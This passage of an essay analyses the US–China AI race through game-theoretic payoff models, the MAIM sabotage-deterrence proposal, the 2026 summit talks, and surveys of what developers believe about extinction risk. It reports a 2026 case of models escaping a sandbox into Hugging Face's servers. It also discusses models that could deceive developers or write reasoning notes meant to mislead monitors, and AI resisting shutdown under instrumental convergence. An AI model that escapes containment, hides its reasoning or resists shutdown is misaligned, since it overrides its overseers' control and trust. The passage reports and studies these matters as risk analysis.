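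In the example above, A would benefit from giving up some chance of winning to reduce the risk of losing control, even if it cared a lot about winning. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent risk of losing control, and slowing down reduces its chance of winning to 70 percent. A is still better off if slowing down also cuts the risk to 16 percent. If B's win is worth 0.9 to A instead of 0.6, cutting the risk to 19 percent is enough.

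In practice, it is hard to know how large the lead is. Estimates run from two months to two years, so a six-month pause could use up a quarter of the lead or let the rival move ahead. Theft could also erase the lead before anyone used it to work on safety.

The leader must also want to stop. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's version of this plan for assuming that the US government would make safety an important goal once it was ahead. They say the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI globally but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to wait while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war without doing more harm than Americans could bear.

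### When restraint becomes stable

So far we have assumed that B's choice does not depend on A's. If B starts racing because A did, A takes on the extra danger without improving its chances of winning. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do, and the level of danger determines what kind of game they are playing.

Suppose that a side racing alone wins 80 percent of the time, and that if both race, or neither does, each wins half the time. The risk of losing control is 10 percent if both hold back. These are A's expected results for two assumptions about how much racing adds:

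| Risk if one races, and if both race | Both hold back | Only A races | Both race | Only B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 20% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 25%, 30% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

With the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by racing whatever B does. With the higher risks, racing is still better for A if B races, but holding back is better if B holds back. If B ranks the outcomes the same way, this is a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, and neither has a reason to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep.

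Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same kind of game by adjusting their original payoffs. They lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has its own benefits.

Lowering the value of a two-sided race does not by itself remove the temptation to race. A would still prefer 4 to 3, and 1 to 0. Restraint is stable only if it is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made that case more strongly by reducing the payoff for racing alone to reflect the chance that a lone racer loses control. They say that only the order of their payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. The table therefore summarises their judgement, and someone who expects a lone racer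 to gain much more can reject it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing imply a trust dilemma. People want to race because they think superintelligence would overpower every other country's armed forces. If they are right, losing control of it would be disastrous for the country that built it. Such an advantage would also probably require capabilities to increase extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling them.

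Racing can still be rational. In their own example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that puts national survival first would therefore build it. An agreement would change that decision if it cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

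How much trust a state needs before it should hold back depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a two-sided race, and 0 to being the only one to hold back. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. The threshold is 33 percent with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, taken literally, and 63 percent with the payoffs in the second row of the table above. So a government could agree that the game is a trust dilemma and still race because it doesn't trust its rival enough.

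Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest inspections to show whether a rival is keeping its promise, and penalties for breaking it. In their original prisoner's dilemma, a penalty worth more than 1 for racing would make restraint stable, and one worth more than 2 would make it the best choice even against a rival that raced. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties that strong. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are too similar to separate easily, which is a good reason for doubt, although a project using a large share of a country's chips would be harder to disguise than a small one.

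### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad losing control would have to be for a moratorium to serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe at −*C*, so if *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

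The result depends on *C* and on how far ahead one state is. The thresholds below follow from their formulas, assuming that *W* is 1 (a rival's win is worth nothing) and that luck plays a small part in who wins. The leading state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both are equally careful.

| | Low *C* | Intermediate *C* | High *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6: both race | 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race | Above 8.9: both pause |
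| One state ahead | Below 1.4: both race | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | Above 3.6: both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the world in which both states race "Preemption" and the one in which both pause "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", two equal states could both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader would rather pause than add to the danger, but the follower sees a chance to overtake it. With the figures used here, the leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

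Reducing the advantage of winning makes a pause easier to reach. If *W* is 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help even if it didn't make the technology safer.

In this model, if a state's rival pauses, the state's payoff is 0.804 for racing and 0.8 for pausing too. These figures use the running example's values of 0.6 for a rival's win and 0 for a catastrophe. The advantage of racing is so small that valuing a catastrophe even slightly below 0 would reverse it.

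But the word "moratorium" is misleading here, because a state that pauses in these equations can still win, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. This is closer to slow development with perfect precautions than to a ban. If a long pause still left some danger, pausing would be less attractive than it is in the model. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: each state chooses only once, and the model treats it as a single actor, although real governments also have to win elections.

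They argue that governments' perception of *C* is rising, citing public opinion, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues' description of the present American administration suggests the opposite trend. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it may have influenced the choice of evidence that opinion is moving towards a ban.

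### Why a rival might attack first

If American superintelligence would make China's nuclear weapons useless, China has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman think China might strike data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

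They think a country could avoid this danger only if its rival didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. A rival that didn't understand wouldn't be racing, so there would be less need to race against it. Secrecy would be difficult, because a rival could watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. A rival that expected to win would have less reason to attack, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Good security could also make matters worse, because if China can't keep up by stealing the results, attacking looks more attractive.

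An invented example shows when an attack might make sense to China. Suppose China values staying secure at 1, and American domination or nuclear war at 0. An attack has a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If it doesn't, it has a 70 percent chance of stopping the American project. Attacking is better than waiting if China thinks the project has more than about a 26 percent chance of giving the United States dominance. Doubts about whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage make an attack less likely, but only if China shares them. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei gave China and Russia a reason to worry when he wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

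Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, would be more dangerous during an AI race.

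War could also start by mistake. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily measure what an AI system would do for an army, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if military AI shortens the time for decisions, leaders may not have time to use a hotline.

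### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rival countries would start with secret sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles.

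Unlike an agreement based on trust, MAIM would let each country protect itself without believing the other's promises. It would also slow development, giving researchers and governments more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take MAIM seriously for these reasons but can't decide whether it would make the world safer.

They worry that the milder threats might stop working. State cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to well-defended targets, even in wartime, and AI could help a project find and repair its own weaknesses. That would leave only missiles, and a government that wrongly believed a data centre was training a superintelligence could start a nuclear war.

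The other side must also understand the threat. Governments had already seen what nuclear weapons could do when they built a strategy around them. Under MAIM, governments would have to agree in advance which kinds of AI work were intolerable, although the technology would keep changing. A country that didn't believe in superintelligence might start such work without realising that others considered it intolerable.

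MAIM probably couldn't last, because its obvious targets are the huge data centres that developers may one day no longer need. In the meantime, countries might train AI systems to resist and outwit foreign enemies, which could make those systems better at resisting their owners too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that countries would probably train their systems to favour their own side anyway, so it isn't clear how much MAIM would add to this danger.

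Doubts about whether countries would really attack apply to both arguments. If bombing a nuclear power's data centre is too dangerous to be a believable threat, MAIM won't prevent a race, but a racing country also has less reason to fear the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman predict.

### How the race story spread

Most arguments for racing assume that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks, examined this assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world was created and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or in public evidence of where China puts its money and other resources.

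Rendall and colleagues also cite *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim study technology companies' influence on the US–China "AI race". The industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of this race. OpenAI, for instance, argued that some rules on using copyrighted material would hurt America's prospects against China. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has published the claim that a Chinese victory is the greatest single risk from AI.

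These companies benefit if Washington believes them, since it may then regulate them less. Rendall and colleagues compare them with groups in earlier arms races that had inside information and used it to exaggerate foreign threats and get the policies they wanted. But some of the people making these claims probably believe them, and the claims could be true even though they help the companies.

### Is China racing?

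In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few signs of a real race on either side. Governments were spending relatively little on frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its survival would hardly let its companies give their models away. The United States has not always acted as though it were racing, since it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

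Chinese diplomacy also doesn't fit well with a secret rush to build superintelligence. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would help set rules for AI. According to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, he wanted AI to be a "public good for the international community". But a country that is behind has good reason to favour international rules that might slow the leader, and Chinese officials suggested basing the organisation in Shanghai.

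The best public evidence on the other side is a plan announced by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the plan to argue against an American moratorium. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to develop superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government does, or that Alibaba would slow down if American companies did, which would make it a racer rather than an ordinary competitor.

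On the public evidence, China wants to catch up in AI generally, and there is much less sign of a national drive to reach superintelligence first. China could be hiding such a project, but Katzke and Futerman's reasons for thinking that the United States couldn't conceal one apply to China too, especially since a crash programme would need a large part of China's limited supply of advanced chips.

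That could change quickly if American talk of a race convinces Chinese officials that they must not lose. This possibility weakens the argument that a rival will race anyway, which rests on the assumption that the rival has already decided.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Washington in late September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The two governments also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

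Neither side agreed to slow down. CBS News reports that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress because it was behind.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

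Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Such an agreement could reduce the danger of a machine starting a nuclear war. The Chinese account is less specific. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

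The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. An international limit on AI development therefore looks unlikely while he is president.

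The competition over chips also continued. China objected to the Commerce Department's tighter rules on rented computing power, which date from 16 November. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new restriction on China's access to chips took effect on the day the presidents met. It quotes analysts who thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year. One said Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". George Chen, a consultant interviewed for The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought trust would be easier to build in farm trade than in AI or chips. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in December.

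An incident channel could help prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American data centre failed, for example, China could use the channel to say that it wasn't responsible. But the channel can't show either country whether the other is racing, and in a trust dilemma each needs to know that before it can safely hold back.

Exchanging testing methods could be useful even if the race continues. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to give its safety research away. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the running example, where B wins half the time, cutting B's risk of losing control by ten percentage points is worth 0.03 to A. A would lose that benefit if B responded by going faster, as Stafford, Trager and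 Dafoe's model suggests it might.

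## What developers know and believe about the danger

People who say that AI developers don't understand the danger may mean different things. An engineer may never have heard that AI could escape human control, she may have picked up the idea from a film without knowing why some researchers take it seriously, or she may know their arguments well and think they are wrong. She would be unworried in all three cases, but her lack of worry is evidence about the danger only if she has examined the arguments.

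A clear explanation could be enough to change the mind of a developer who has never heard the arguments about the danger, but one who has already rejected them would need new evidence or a better argument.

### Knowing the words

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about what they knew and believed. (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

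Field asked how well participants knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. This idea is central to MIRI's case. Only 21 percent of participants knew the term well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all, but the detailed results don't support that.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.

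Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are eight of them, with each group's average rating:

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
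| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

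The 77 percent in the top row (78 in the abstract) doesn't establish a consensus that AI is dangerous. 43 percent thought people overstate the risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Someone can believe that engineers ought to worry about bridges collapsing and still expect very few to collapse. The averages for safety researchers also come from a tiny group, probably seven people, since each average is a whole number of sevenths.

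Participants less familiar with the safety terms tended to be less worried. Another term was *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among participants who knew at least a fair amount about it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

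His data can't establish that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the other way round, and a researcher who decided years ago that AGI was a fantasy has had little reason to learn the field's terms.

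Mixing professions could produce the same pattern even if learning the term changed nobody's mind. Suppose 10 of 100 experts are safety researchers, who all know the term and are all worried. Of the other 90, nine know the term, and a third are worried both among those who know it and among those who don't. Then 13 of the 19 experts who know the term are worried, or 68 percent, compared with 27 of the 81 who don't, or 33 percent.

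Field's vocabulary test also doesn't measure whether people know the ideas. About half his participants expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which is a large part of what "instrumental convergence" means. Since 63 percent barely knew that term, some of them must have accepted the idea without being familiar with its name.

His reading experiment is a better test of whether information changes minds. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; an extract from Situational Awareness; or a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants were slightly more worried afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Only 87 people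 got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also read for only five minutes, which is little time to learn about the subject.

These results depend on who replied. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and he found most of the safety researchers through the AI safety fellowship that funded his work. If about 85 of the 111 respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, the share among everyone he contacted could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent, depending on what the others think. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses alone don't narrow the range.

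### Five percent of what?

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals, about 15 percent of those it invited. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news outlets followed in January 2024 with headlines that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

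The question covered more than that. It asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected people to live on for ever as the pets of machines should have counted that outcome too. AI Impacts also gave different participants different versions of the question, and the answers varied:

| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
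|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Chance that this happens within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the last figure should not be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, an effect psychologists have often found in other forecasts. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates, so a journalist could truthfully report 5 percent or 19 percent from the same survey. In the organisation's 2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered (17 percent of those invited), the medians for the first and last versions were also 5 and 10 percent.

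Wording affected the same researchers' forecasts of progress even more. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about fully automating every occupation, the forecast was also 50%, but by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them would take 69 years longer.

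In October 2025, a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers was reported as finding the opposite. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the survey "suggests not". The two results may be compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might still worry more about fraud or unemployment if they think those are already happening.

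Most of the people in these surveys don't build frontier systems. A conference author may work on medical scans or the mathematics of optimisation, and may know no more than the public about models that companies haven't released. About one in six people in Field's sample worked in industry, which includes any company with a machine-learning team. The people who train the most capable models have information that other researchers lack. They also chose the job, so they may be unusually optimistic about the technology or unusually convinced of its power.

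### What the builders have said

Some developers were alarmed by the prospect of advanced AI before they started building it. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement on extinction that David Krueger had initiated. Its single sentence calls for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading American developers have therefore known about the risk for years and have said publicly that it is serious. But signers did not have to give a probability or agree on how extinction might happen. Someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could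 have signed sincerely.

Few company heads have offered numbers. Amodei said in a podcast interview released in October 2023 that the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 percent. In September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, that AI had a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. Hassabis has called the risk "non-zero".

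On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay admitting that no laboratory had solved the problems of monitoring and aligning advanced AI, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026). One difficulty he describes concerns the working notes that a model writes while it reasons. Developers read these notes to look for bad intentions, which works best if the model has no reason to write them for an audience. The newest models reason while using live tools, talking with people, and working alongside thousands of other AI agents, so it is becoming harder for developers to keep the notes separate from these activities.

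The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned as a safety researcher at Anthropic. He accused leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* reports that Amodei also acknowledged that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction.

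In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who had co-written the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he still thinks a good future is possible, but only if the whole industry leaves its "default path". Wang's employer, Mark Zuckerberg, had recently dismissed such fears as exaggerated, so Meta's leaders do not share a single view of the danger.

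Less senior staff have also spoken up. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter when it appeared in July 2026. On 24 November, Axios reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too risky ever to release. OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*, a Korean article about the Axios report, relays one anonymous researcher's explanation that models much cleverer than their developers could deceive them, and that many of the safeguards that have worked so far would then fail.

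These warnings don't show how many developers share the concern. The number of signatures on a letter means little without the number of people who saw it and didn't sign. Some of them may have disagreed, while others may have feared for their jobs or not got round to it. Anonymous employees who contact reporters are also unlikely to be typical.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance of existential catastrophe because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. That is six times the AI Impacts median, but people usually take a job in AI safety because they already think the risk is large.

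Other surveys of specialists in catastrophic risk have produced lower figures. A reader of *existential risk from ai survey results*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that people willing to publish an estimate under their own names may tend to have lower ones, and that knowing Bensinger was asking might have influenced his respondents. The reader also noted that experts at an earlier conference estimated only the chance that superintelligence would cause extinction by 2100. That estimate leaves out later disasters and ones that people survive.

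### Knowing the arguments and rejecting them

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, knows the arguments about the danger and puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent. In 2019 he debated instrumental convergence with Stuart Russell on Facebook. Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct their mistakes long before a machine became dangerous.

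LeCun also thinks the idea of an AI takeover comes largely from people projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Humans evolved in groups that competed for status, so they tend to assume that anything intelligent will try to dominate. But Russell's robot doesn't need an instinct to dominate. LeCun's stronger reply is that engineers can design the robot's job differently.

The two sides disagree mainly about engineering. LeCun would be right that the coffee problem is manageable if developers could reliably give a system the goals and safeguards they chose, but MIRI denies that current training methods let them do this. LeCun expects large language models to be a dead end and human-level AI to have a different design, one that pursues objectives set by engineers. His confidence in safeguards is based on that design, so it may not be justified if human-level AI is built from language models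 instead.

Other dissenters think the warnings are partly salesmanship. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (2026), the Chinese science writer Fang Shimin reports that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thought the danger was exaggerated. He also quotes the chief executive of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, who compared AI developers talking about danger to an air-conditioner salesman talking about global warming. Calling a product dangerous does make it sound impressive. But Nvidia sells chips to the companies that might slow down, so Huang has a commercial reason to play down the danger. A sales motive is also hard to attribute to Coxon, who gave up his job.

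In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's servers to look for material about the test. Many people treated this as a preview of something worse. Hugging Face's chief executive remained unconvinced, even though his own company had been a victim and he knew as much about the damage as anyone outside OpenAI.

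Fang is between the two camps. He thinks people who fear extinction have read too much science fiction, since he doesn't consider today's AI truly intelligent. But he thinks AI that can rewrite itself without human judgement could get out of control and cause major disasters. One respondent to Field's survey saw the real danger in harms that build up slowly, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that make wars more likely, and did not fear a rogue machine.

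### Chinese laboratories

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories see extinction as a distant worry because their models trail America's by months or more. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, published in September 2026, quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their systems are more advanced. She adds that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of evaluating AI's effects on society. If she is right, the two groups may disagree partly because they have worked with different systems. But if the lag is only months, the danger would not stay distant for Chinese engineers for long.

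Their employers have ambitious plans. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, as "a very plain idea". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports both remarks and gives his impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That would explain why they discuss self-improvement so calmly, since an engineer who expects it to level off near human ability has less reason to fear losing control. But this is one blogger's reading of public remarks, and executives speaking in public have products to promote.

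American developers may not know much about what their Chinese competitors believe. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson questioned a dozen specialists. He had often heard people in the AI industry admit that they weren't experts on China and then defend America's strategy by citing what China would do. He also writes that several AI experts had insisted for years that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not really believe in AGI.

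### What Beijing has published

China's internet regulator has described loss of control in terms that MIRI might have used. In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, it warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources by itself, copy itself, and end up "competing with humanity for control". According to Mint, the regulator added in the 2026 edition that AI was becoming more capable of deception. Xi Jinping called for human control of AI in July, and did so again in Shenzhen four months later.

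Other officials have different priorities. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI's dangers on 13 September 2026, a few days after the warnings from Anthropic's staff. He did not mention extinction, as Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. He worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns that could damage social stability, followed by cyberattacks that steal sensitive data. Chen almost certainly knew about the American warnings, because the Global Times had reported on 10 September that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

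The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, and its related publications have been less consistent than outsiders might expect. In June 2026 its sister journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in which Yang Jianlei argues that AI is a tool for extending human abilities and has no mind of its own. He warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. On 15 July *Qiushi* published a similar article under the pen name Wen Ping, *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let technology always be a human tool". Four days later a commentator on its website listed the risks as biased algorithms, people seeing only one point of view, and misuse of data, in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026).

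On 24 July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the *Qiushi* website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), in which Zhong Yan writes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction. Zhong explains the philosopher's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Zhong also points out that even if everything an AI agent says is safe, it could combine hundreds or thousands of small actions into a result its designers never imagined. The article also gives LeCun's view. But Zhong blames the incident on America's preference for markets over safety and proposes better regulation alongside continued development, so a Chinese official could accept the whole article without changing any plans.

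In mid-November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. As jacquesthibs points out, others may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发, the term translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself.

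In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that today's method of training AI on human feedback would very probably fail with superintelligence. He would rather slow down a little and build proper safety foundations than lead humanity into irreversible danger. He also thought the safest superintelligence would develop its own empathy and moral intuition instead of following values that people had imposed. The following month, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), headlined "Better slow than sorry", gave his views in English.

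Zeng was speaking as a scholar, so his interview committed the Party to less than an article in its theory journal might. Still, the People's Daily let him recommend a slower pace, and *Qiushi* made no such recommendation ten months later. The November article is good evidence that people who write for the Party know the argument about extinction and are allowed to publish it. Xi's public statements don't show whether he finds it convincing.

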